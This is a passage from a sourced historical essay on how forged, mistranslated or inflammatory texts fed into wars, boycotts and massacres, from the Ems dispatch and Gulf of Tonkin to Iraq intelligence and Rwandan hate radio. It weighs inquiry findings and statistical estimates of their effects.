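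The propaganda was therefore not enough to cause mass killing on its own, though it may have been necessary. Robinson thinks violence on this scale was unlikely without the army's campaign to portray the PKI as evil, its decision to destroy the party, and the organisation and transport to do it. He does not describe a region where the army set out to kill without such propaganda, so the comparison can't show how many people would have died without the stories.

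The mutilation story was mainly a pretext for the army leaders who planned the massacre. The dates suggest that they and their allies did not need it to make up their minds. On 4 October, three days before the first report of gouged eyes, Aceh's executive council declared that the people had a duty to help annihilate the movement "along with its lackeys". The New York Review of Books, reviewing a study of the army's own documents, says the documents prove that the army planned the massacre.

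For the civilians who joined in, it may have been more than that. The army also claimed to have found PKI death lists and freshly dug mass graves, and its allies told people that they must "kill or be killed". This is the fear of attack that de Figueiredo and Weingast described. Robinson says most perpetrators' accounts emphasise these discoveries as the reason they had no choice, though killers have a motive for claiming self-defence. The tribunal also heard evidence that soldiers repeated the mutilation story to women and girls while arresting and sexually abusing them. The tribunal called the propaganda essential to the attack, but did not try to separate its effect from that of the troops.

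Anderson (2013), in *Impunity and Reenactment*, concludes from cases like this one that large-scale mass murder within a country is always the work of the state, acting through its own forces or the civilians it mobilises. If he is right, an outsider's text could cause killing on this scale only by influencing a government or by reaching people a government was willing to arm.

### The hacked news agency in Qatar

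On 24 May 2017, hackers posted false remarks on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency, in which Qatar's emir supposedly called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprinted Washington Post report, includes Qatar's claim that it sent alerts within 45 minutes saying the information was false. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting the remarks.

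Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt immediately banned Qatari media. On 5 June, twelve days after the hack, they cut diplomatic and trade ties. They ordered Qatari nationals to leave and closed their borders to Qatar, whose only land border is with Saudi Arabia. The boycott lasted until January 2021. It was a state crisis because it suddenly threatened Qatar's trade and its peace with its neighbours, though it did not lead to mass violence.

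US intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or hired someone to do it. The UAE denied any role. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017) also lists the UAE as the suspected sponsor, but it cites the same Washington Post report, so it is not independent confirmation.

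The quarrel with Qatar was much older than the false remarks that appeared to trigger the crisis. In 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had accused Qatar of sheltering their political dissidents, funding terrorism and using its media to destabilise its neighbours. Qatar promised some changes in 2014 but did little. Snopes (2017) dates the start of the crisis to the publication of the false remarks, and the first sanctions followed at once. When the boycotting states issued 13 demands in 2017, they again told Qatar to close Al Jazeera. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the fake comments a pretext. Qatar has an interest in saying so, but the US State Department, which had no such interest, also suggested that the complaints about terrorism funding were a cover for old grievances.

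Even the timing has a rival explanation. US President Donald Trump had met Gulf leaders in Saudi Arabia days before the hack, and after the boycott began he suggested that his visit had led to it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the remarks were a pretext for the boycott. The four governments had twelve days to check Qatar's denial, and any government that had planted the remarks would have known they were false. US officials did not know whether Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or Egypt had taken part in the hack, so leaders in those countries may have believed the remarks at first. The hack may have hastened the boycott or made it easier to defend in public, but the four governments might well have found another pretext.

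The case also involved more than text. An AI that only outputs text could have written the emir's remarks, but it could not have broken into the news agency's website, and the remarks looked official because they appeared there.

### What archives can and cannot show

Proving that a text is false is often easier than finding out who wrote it. Graves needed only an older book to expose the Protocols, but a century of research has not identified their author. How people used a text is often better documented than who wrote it. Donald im Thurn, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his diary that he had alerted the Conservative Party's headquarters to the Zinoviev letter and obtained a promise of a £10,000 reward.

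Sales figures show how many people might have read a text, but not how many changed their vote or joined a militia because of it. When a text spreads widely, it is also hard to find people who didn't encounter it to compare with those who did. Nearly every newspaper carried the Zinoviev letter in 1924, and in Indonesia the army controlled almost all the news.

Quick exposure did not reliably prevent harm either. Qatar denied the emir's remarks within an hour, while the Indonesian autopsies were not made public for 22 years. In both cases, the people spreading the story carried on. They already had the power to act and did not need the story to be true.

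The Protocols survived exposure partly because many readers already believed in the conspiracy. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that it exists, and the Protocols raise this to 90%. Learning that they are forged only takes her back to 80%, whereas a reader who started at 5% would return to 5%. Exposure therefore works best on people whom the text itself persuaded and does little to change the minds of those who already agreed with it.

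Some believers even treated the exposure of the Protocols as confirmation, and anyone who reasons this way will become more confident with each correction. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler wrote that the *Frankfurter Zeitung*'s repeated claims that the Protocols were a forgery were the best proof that they were genuine.

Hagemeister thinks that opponents of the Protocols also contributed to their success. In place of a Jewish conspiracy, these opponents offered an exciting tale of secret agents and sinister reactionaries, parts of which were false. He doesn't measure how much this helped the Protocols, but believers can attack the errors in a refutation. Rathje, who analysed 200 Facebook posts from the ten largest German-language conspiracy pages, also raises the possibility that the Protocols still circulate partly because of their early refutation. The posts can show how believers use the text today,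 but not whether it would have faded sooner if nobody had exposed it.

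## False reports that preceded wars

A false report to a government may need only a few readers to do serious damage, far fewer than the Protocols needed, because a president or a cabinet can order an attack without first persuading the soldiers who carry it out. Misleading texts reached governments shortly before wars or escalations in 1870, 1964 and 2003. Historians still disagree about how much difference these texts made.

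### The Ems dispatch

In July 1870, France and Prussia were quarrelling over the Spanish throne. Spain had offered it to Prince Leopold, a relative of the Prussian king, Wilhelm I, but Leopold withdrew after France objected and hinted at war. On 13 July, the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, acting for his government, approached Wilhelm on the promenade at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never again to support such a candidacy. Wilhelm politely refused.

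Heinrich Abeken, an official travelling with the king, telegraphed an account to Chancellor Otto von Bismarck in Berlin. Abeken added that the king thought the press and Prussia's ambassadors might be told of the demand and the refusal.

Bismarck made the account more provocative mainly by shortening it. According to Abeken, the king had told Benedetti that he was still waiting for news of Leopold's withdrawal. When the news came, the king sent an aide to confirm it and to say that he had nothing further to tell the ambassador. Bismarck cut the king's explanation and the aide's confirmation. In Bismarck's version, Benedetti made his demand and the king refused to see him again.

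Bismarck released this text the same evening to newspapers and foreign embassies. A translation error then made it more insulting. The French news agency Havas left the German word *Adjutant* untranslated. It means a high-ranking aide, but the similar French word means a non-commissioned officer. Most French newspapers printed the story on 14 July, and crowds in Paris demanded war. France mobilised the next day and declared war on 19 July, six days after Bismarck released the text.

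Bismarck told friends that his text would act like a red rag on the French bull, and he later encouraged the belief that he had planned the war long in advance. Some historians think the dispatch had little effect on France's decision, because Napoleon III had already chosen war to strengthen his regime and France expected to win. The French demand supports this view, since France had already got what it first asked for and risked war for a guarantee of little practical value. But a government that leans towards war can still back down, and angry crowds make that harder. The dispatch also stirred national feeling in the southern German states, which had been wary of Prussia, so it may have helped unite the Germans even if it didn't cause the war.

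France's ministers could easily check the story, because Benedetti had been there. His reports to Paris made little difference once the newspapers had printed Bismarck's version.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer gathering intelligence off their coast. Two days later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok's study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), concluded that the second attack never happened. On the night of the reported attack, the North Vietnamese navy was trying to salvage two boats damaged on 2 August.

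The error began at Phu Bai in South Vietnam, where American Marines intercepted part of a message telling boats to prepare for "military operations". They sent an urgent warning of an attack on the destroyers. But the message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long movement, such as a voyage. Navy analysts in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling. They gave it a lower priority, so their report came out about two hours after the shooting stopped.

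The destroyers' crews were therefore expecting an attack when objects appeared on their radar in the dark. The *Turner Joy* fired over 300 rounds. The crews thought they were dodging more than two dozen torpedoes, but the sonar was mostly picking up noise from the ships' own propellers as they turned. Pilots overhead saw no enemy boats. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, the Marines reported that the torpedo boats from their first warning needed a tow to port.

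Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, expressed doubts within an hour of the supposed battle's end and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. President Lyndon Johnson approved air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases within three hours of the end of the shooting, without waiting for a search.

His officials still wanted confirmation, and a second mistaken text seemed to provide it. That afternoon, the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, including the words "we had sacrificed two ships". The navy's analysts had translated the same passage as "two comrades" and sent their version to the NSA nearly three hours earlier. Hanyok found that the NSA had probably joined two separate messages, one of them about the fighting on 2 August. The intercept's timestamp also showed that the North Vietnamese had prepared it barely an hour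 after the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on a battle that lasted about two hours.

Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence that an attack had taken place. Two of the five came from this one translation. Johnson later wrote that experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men, so he had some warning that the evidence was ambiguous. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam on 5 August.

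After these early mistakes, Hanyok concludes, NSA staff deliberately skewed the record. Their October chronology of the incident used only six of 59 relevant intelligence reports, and all six could suggest that North Vietnam was the aggressor. He rejects the idea that the White House pressured them to do this. They apparently believed the attack had happened and explained away evidence against it.

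The charge of deliberate skewing is disputed. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no attack occurred, but denied that the agency had mishandled the intelligence. Giles suggested that the original Vietnamese text may be missing because of routine disposal. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that the head of another intelligence agency had written in 1967 that the original intercepts were still in storage. That weakens Giles's explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone hid the text.

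On 7 August, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Officials had drafted such a resolution in June, but Johnson had held it back because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. The false report mainly gave him an opportunity to get it passed.

The false report probably mattered more for the air strikes. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine Johnson ordering them without the intercepts. But he also lists real attacks on Americans over the following months that could have justified a resolution, and Johnson began sustained bombing only after one of them, in February 1965. Without the false report, the United States might therefore still have escalated, but later.

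In a similar incident on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Commanders prepared another strike, but a search the next day found no debris, and Johnson never ordered the strike. Waiting for the search may have prevented an attack, though Johnson also had less need for a new incident after Congress had passed the resolution.

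### Curveball and the Niger papers

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States and Britain claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence agencies also believed he was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Investigators later found no significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The claims drew on many sources, two of which have especially well-documented histories.

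Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The service would not let the Americans question him, but it shared accounts of its interviews. The Pentagon's human intelligence service turned these accounts into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the *Case Study* by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed. The Pentagon service's officials did not try to check whether Curveball was honest, because they thought that was the analysts' job.

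The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible, and they found it detailed and technically sound. When satellite images showed a wall across a route that he said the mobile laboratories used, the analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true.

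In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but one source, Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports and the others only one each. The Pentagon had already declared one of the others a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report.

Some CIA officers became more worried about Curveball that autumn. According to one of them, a representative of the service handling him said privately that he was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that the service would deny this if asked. At a December meeting, a CIA officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly, but an analyst defended his information and prevailed.

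On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Powell's biological weapons claim relied mainly on the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. Nobody had told Powell about the doubts about his reliability. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

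The Niger papers were much easier to check. They supposedly recorded a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent reports about the deal to the CIA, including what it called the agreement's "verbatim text". The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but thought an Iraqi delegation in 1999 had wanted to discuss uranium.

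An Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. State Department analysts doubted them that month, but the CIA's analysts did not get copies for several months. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. CIA officials had reviewed the speech, but nobody in the intelligence agencies asked him to remove the line.

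The United States gave copies of the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in early February 2003. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the inspectors recognised the forgery immediately. VOA reported that the inspectors compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government. The paper describing the agreement cited an outdated law and gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that day was a Friday.

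The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced on 7 March that the papers were "not authentic", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Exposing the forgery did not stop the invasion, which began on 20 March, but it also left the rest of the case for war in place. The IAEA warned in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

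### Error, pressure and the limits of inquiries

The Silberman-Robb Commission told Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission blamed poor collection and analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. But it also quoted an analyst as saying that the Department of Energy "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The analyst said nobody had pressured the department, but officials can avoid an unwelcome conclusion without being ordered to.

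The commission also said it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments", according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. It could therefore clear politicians of pressuring analysts without deciding whether the politicians had exaggerated the analysts' findings.

In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the main conclusions of the October 2002 assessment were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The committee's *Niger Conclusions* add that analysts could reasonably suspect Iraq of seeking uranium until October 2002, when the forged papers became available to check.

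The committee approved a study of politicians' statements in February 2004 but released the results only in June 2008 (Prados, *U.S. Intelligence and Iraq WMD*). The study found that many claims about weapons had matched the intelligence at the time, but that claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. The available intelligence also did not support several specific weapons claims (Crail, 2008, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Bad intelligence therefore explains only some of the false statements.

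Britain's Butler review of 2004 found no evidence of deliberate distortion or culpable negligence, though it criticised the government's published dossier for leaving out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. It also judged the British claim about African uranium well founded, because it rested on intelligence other than the forged papers. By June 2003, however, the CIA no longer thought there was enough other evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

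The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, also examined the decision to go to war. It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but concluded that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also published a note from July 2002 in which Tony Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". The note also listed serious difficulties, so it doesn't prove that Blair had committed himself unconditionally. But he wrote it about two months before the dossier appeared, which suggests that the dossier did not persuade him.

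Investigators in all these inquiries knew which warnings had proved correct, while analysts at the time had to pick them out from many that hadn't. The Silberman-Robb Commission acknowledged this and thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. It criticised analysts for turning that suspicion into a presumption. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, for example, some analysts treated the explanation as a cover story and so as further evidence of a nuclear programme. Some believers in the Protocols had treated denials in much the same way.

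Witnesses also have reputations to protect. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes one officer's account of warning the CIA director, George Tenet, about Curveball around midnight before Powell's speech. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, told the commission that they did not recall such warnings. McLaughlin said publicly that he would never have allowed Powell to use the material had he known that it probably came from a fabricator. Both the officers and their superiors had reason to remember events in their own favor, so emails from the time are better evidence. They show that at least some officers had recorded doubts about Curveball by December 2002, but they do not show that Tenet heard those doubts.

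Blaming Curveball also suits the people who failed to check his story. He lied, but others described him as credible and presented his claims as coming from several sources.

Agencies can also delay embarrassing findings. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by the National Security Archive, senior NSA officials resisted releasing Hanyok's study because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The public first saw the study in 2005, four years after he wrote it and 41 years after the incident. Even a prompt and candid inquiry usually examines why officials believed a report, not whether they would have gone to war without it.

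### How few readers it took

Each of these texts had to convince more than one reader to have its effect, but fewer people than it takes to form a riot. The table gives rough estimates of how long a basic check would have taken.

| Text | Whose acceptance mattered most | Time needed for a check | Did the decision come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ems dispatch | France's emperor, ministers and legislators, under pressure from crowds | About a day, to compare it with the ambassador's account | Disputed, but France was already risking war |
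| Tonkin intercepts | Johnson, McNamara and a few military chiefs for the strikes; Congress for the resolution | Minutes to compare the translations; until morning to search for wreckage | No for the strikes; officials had drafted the resolution two months earlier |
| Curveball's reports | A few analysts and managers, then Powell and his audience | Perhaps months, because Americans could not question him | Disputed |
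| Niger papers | The officials who assessed the claim and reviewed Bush's speech | Hours or days once an expert had the papers | Disputed |

The Tonkin air strikes are the strongest example of a false report leading to violence when only a few people needed to believe it. Johnson could order the strikes without Congress or the public believing the report. Iraq is a weaker example because Congress authorised force in October 2002, nearly four months before Powell's speech, and many people in both countries had to accept some version of the argument for war. But Congress and the public still depended on the judgment of a small group who could see the secret evidence.

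A president can also act on a report that almost nobody else has seen, whereas a rioter usually needs to know that others have heard the same call. This secrecy keeps critics from checking the report. Outside inspectors quickly exposed the Niger papers as forgeries once they had copies, but for months only officials could have done so, and they failed to look closely.

More readers would have helped only if they had checked the reports independently. Suppose five officials each have a 50% chance of spotting a false report. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If four of them trust the fifth, it is 50%. Many officials handled the Tonkin and Iraq reports, but they often relied on the same translation, the same source or the same belief about the enemy. Curveball's 100 reports could look like a large body of evidence, but they all depended on one man's honesty.

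Having time to check a report doesn't help if leaders don't want to know whether it is true. Officers have caught other false alarms within minutes, but Qatar's neighbours had twelve days to examine the fake remarks that hackers had posted and still imposed their boycott. A false report may be most dangerous when it reaches a leader who is undecided or looking for a reason to act, at a time when waiting seems risky. Johnson faced an election opponent who favoured a tougher policy, and according to Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, he "did not like to deal with uncertainties".

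The Tonkin case is also the closest of these to ordinary uses of AI. The texts that misled Washington were a warning, a translation and several summaries, and most of the people who wrote them seem to have believed them. An output-only system that translated and summarised intercepts could make the same mistakes without trying to persuade anyone. An official who saw only its English version could not tell that "ships" might be a mistranslation of "comrades".

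## Hate radio in Rwanda in verdicts, interviews and statistics

The Rwandan radio station RTLM reached anyone within range who had a radio, whereas the intercepts that misled Washington in 1964 had to convince only a few officials. Judges, a political scientist and an economist have tried to determine how RTLM's broadcasts affected the genocide. They disagree about how far the signal travelled, whether the worst broadcasts came before or after most of the killing, and how many people took part because of the broadcasts.

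### The station and its backers

In the early 1990s, about a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi and most of the rest were Hutu. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda in October 1990. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a peace agreement with the rebels in August 1993. On 6 April 1994, someone shot down his plane, and within days extremists from Hutu parties took over the government. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, as well as many moderate Hutu, before the RPF won the war in July.

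RTLM went on air in July 1993. It mixed propaganda with popular music, phone-in programmes and gossip, and soon became the most popular station in the country. On the morning after Habyarimana's death, the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, played classical music while RTLM reported the news.

RTLM was officially private, but its owners were close to the government. Members of the ruling party owned most of the station, and Habyarimana was its largest shareholder, according to *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003). This judgment came from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the United Nations set up to try people responsible for the genocide. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had run the state information office, managed the company, wrote editorials and gave journalists texts to read. His deputy, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, was a senior foreign ministry official who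 also helped lead a Hutu-only party with its own militia.

The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, tried to restrain RTLM. He complained to the station in October 1993 and later summoned its managers to two meetings, where they admitted that their journalists had made mistakes. After the second meeting, in February 1994, RTLM mocked him on air. He was preparing to take the matter to the cabinet when he and his family were murdered on 7 April.

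After Habyarimana's death, RTLM called openly for the extermination of the Tutsi. It also broadcast messages encouraging Tutsi to come out of hiding and go home or to the roadblocks, where militias killed them. These messages could lead to deaths by deceiving the victims about where they would be safe, without persuading anyone to kill.

### The Media case

In December 2003, in the Media case, the ICTR convicted Nahimana, Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of the anti-Tutsi newspaper *Kangura*, of genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, incitement to genocide, and persecution and extermination as crimes against humanity. Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences, and Barayagwiza received 35 years.

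Some of these crimes do not require proof that the defendant's words caused a death. The Genocide Convention of 1948 and the ICTR's statute both treat "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" as a separate offence from genocide itself. A person commits it by calling directly and publicly for genocide with the intention of bringing it about, even if every listener ignores the call. Similarly, a gunman who shoots at someone and misses can still be guilty of attempted murder. The law is written this way partly so that courts can act before a massacre happens.

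To convict someone of genocide who had not killed anyone himself, the prosecution had to show that his conduct contributed substantially to the crime. The trial judges found that RTLM had named people whom attackers later killed, and that the broadcasts had contributed "to varying degrees" to these deaths. But a broadcast could contribute substantially to a death without being necessary for it, for example if the militia would have found the same family a day later anyway.

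Incitement to genocide was not an offence under international law when the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, as JusticeInfo's *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007) points out. The tribunal convicted Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of crimes against humanity because he kept calling for the extermination of Jews when he knew it was happening. It acquitted Hans Fritzsche, who ran the propaganda ministry's radio division, because it was not convinced that he intended his broadcasts to incite atrocities.

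The ICTR's appeal judgment, *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), narrowed the Media case considerably. The tribunal could punish only crimes committed in 1994, so the appeal judges reversed findings that relied on earlier conduct. The trial judges had considered older issues of *Kangura* because the newspaper and RTLM ran a quiz in March 1994 whose answers were in those issues. The appeal judges found no proof that all the back issues had returned to circulation, or that the quiz had a substantial link to the killings.

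The appeals judges also quashed most of the original guilty verdicts, according to JusticeInfo. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement because he had failed to stop RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April. He evidently still had some control over the station, since he got it to stop attacking the commander of the UN peacekeepers, General Roméo Dallaire, in late June or early July. But they overturned his conviction for genocide, partly because they found no proof that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April had contributed substantially to the killings. They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a death, the more likely something else had caused the death.

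The International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* lists final sentences of 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze. The Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, argues in *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* that the trial judges blurred the line between hate speech and incitement, and that the appeal judges clarified it. The group had submitted a brief on this question.

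The trial judges also accepted that almost everyone had a radio and listened to RTLM. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces trial testimony from François Xavier Nsanzuwera, who was a prosecutor in Kigali in 1994. He crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April and found the men at each one listening to RTLM. His testimony is good evidence about militias at roadblocks, but it doesn't show what people in villages across the country listened to.

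### Interviews, maps and dates

Straus doubts that RTLM reached most of the places where killings happened. UN statistics suggest that fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio in 1994, although several people could share one. The 1991 census fits the trial judges' view better, but it still recorded radios in only 34% of households.

The station's range is also uncertain. A Rwandan radio technician testified for the prosecution that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter covering Kigali and a few areas to the south and east, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. If he was right, the signal did not reach large areas where people committed genocide, including the southwest. But another witness at the same trial, who had manned a roadblock there, in Cyangugu, said he and others heard their leaders' instructions on RTLM.

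Straus then compared the station's possible range with the dates when the killing began. He had estimates for about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes, the local districts of the time. The killing started immediately after Habyarimana's death in some communes and two weeks or more later in others. In one commune under government control, Giti, there was no genocide.

He tried four possible ranges: the whole country, the Kigali area, the areas described by the technician, and Kigali plus flatter, lower-lying regions. None fitted the conventional view of RTLM well. If the station had reached the whole country and triggered the violence, the killing should have begun everywhere at about the same time. Most of the areas that the technician said had coverage did see early violence, but so did many of the areas that, by his account, had none.

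The fourth comparison is the least convincing. Straus assumed that mountainous regions had worse reception, so he treated early violence there as evidence against an effect of radio. But a village on high ground is more likely to receive a signal, and one of the transmitters stood on a mountain in the northwest, where two of the regions with early violence lay. The early violence in these two regions is therefore consistent with an effect of radio, but also with local politics, because the northwest was a stronghold of Hutu extremists.

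Straus's evidence about the timing of broadcasts is stronger. Most of the killing took place in April, but RTLM's most extreme broadcasts seem to have come later, as the government lost ground to the rebels. In their summary, the trial judges quoted a 4 June broadcast that called for exterminating the enemy because they belonged to one ethnic group, and told listeners to look at people's height and noses.

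However, few transcripts survive from the weeks that matter most. Of the 34 that Straus analysed, 11 have no date and only four come from the month after 6 April. RTLM may have broadcast much worse material that month than those four contain.

In the trial judgment, Straus found about ten attacks that followed a broadcast naming the target. He argues that even 20 times as many, or 200 attacks, would be a small part of a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people. But one attack can kill many people, so comparing attacks with deaths may understate the broadcasts' importance. The count also leaves out listeners who attacked someone RTLM hadn't named.

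In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about radio, about 15% said it had led them to take part. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, often at home, in a market or in a bar. Some who said radio had not influenced them thought the broadcasts were meant for the authorities.

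People who said that radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. The survey can't show whether RTLM influenced some of the most dangerous perpetrators or whether violent people were more likely to listen to it. It may also miss indirect effects, because a man recruited by his neighbour might not know that the neighbour had been acting on a broadcast.

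Straus concluded that RTLM had a "marginal but real" impact. He repeated this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), arguing that radio emboldened extremists and reinforced in-person recruitment but did not cause the genocide.

### Hills as a natural experiment

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated RTLM's effect by comparing villages that could receive the station with similar villages that could not, rather than by asking perpetrators about their motives. It is the published version of Yanagizawa's 2009 draft.

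He began with the Rwandan government's technical details of the transmitters. According to these, the main transmitter was on Mount Muhe and had 1,000 watts of power, ten times as much as the one in Kigali. The technician at the trial had said that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. The coverage map depends on which account is correct.

Software then predicted the signal for every 90-metre square in the country, which gave the share of each village that could receive RTLM. The average share across 1,065 villages was 18.5%. To measure violence, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people prosecuted in each village by the gacaca courts, local courts that tried genocide suspects. He divided the cases into militia violence, a category that included organisers and leaders, and individual violence by ordinary civilians.

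RTLM's owners may have placed the transmitters where they expected the most support, so comparing covered and uncovered regions could be misleading. The study therefore compared villages within the same commune and adjusted for distance from a transmitter, altitude and hilliness. The remaining differences in coverage came largely from hills that happened to stand between a village and a transmitter. Coverage was not significantly related to a village's population or its distance from roads, towns or the border, which suggests that these differences were close to random.

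Villages with full coverage had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none. But full coverage was rare, so a more useful comparison is an increase of one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points, which is a typical difference between villages. One of his estimates, 0.526, implies that this increase raised prosecutions by 12.6% (*e*^(0.526 × 0.225) ≈ 1.126). Across his main models, it raised total participation by 12–13%, militia violence by 13–14% and individual violence by 10–11%.

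As a placebo test, he repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme. If its coverage had also predicted violence, the RTLM result might have reflected something about radio reception in general. He found no significant effect, but the test was imprecise. Radio Rwanda's estimated effect on total violence was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.54, nearly as large as the 0.56 effect he estimated for RTLM in the same model.

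Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of violence. If RTLM led to more deaths in a village, for instance, fewer witnesses would have survived to accuse the killers. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked a household survey from 1999–2000 and found that respondents in villages with better RTLM coverage had lost more of their children. This was true only for households that had lived there during the genocide, and mainly for sons, which is consistent with killers disproportionately targeting males.

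He then estimated how many people would have taken part if no village had received RTLM.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Estimate without RTLM | Difference due to RTLM | Share due to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The total *V*₁ is 509,826 prosecutions and *V*₀ is 459,111, a difference of about 51,000 people, or 10% of *V*₁. (The first two rows add up to slightly more than the total because the estimates are averages from simulations.) The direct effect of coverage in their own village accounts for about 6,000 of the 22,000 militia participants, and spillover from nearby villages that could receive RTLM accounts for the other 16,000 or so.

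These figures are much less certain than they look. The estimate of participation without RTLM has a standard deviation of about 21,000. If the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the number of participants due to RTLM is about 9,000 to 93,000, or 2% to 18% of the total. Yanagizawa-Drott also suggests RTLM may have caused around 50,000 deaths, but this assumes deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

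The spillover estimate needs particular caution. It applies only to villages within 10 kilometres, and he found no clear spillover for individual violence. A village's own coverage, location and terrain explain about 96% of the variation in nearby villages' coverage, so the estimate depends on the remaining 4% or so.

Militia violence seemed to rise sharply only once a large share of a village had coverage. Threshold and common-knowledge models predict something like this, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm the pattern. The effect of full coverage on total violence was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. This may be because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

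### Reception is not listening

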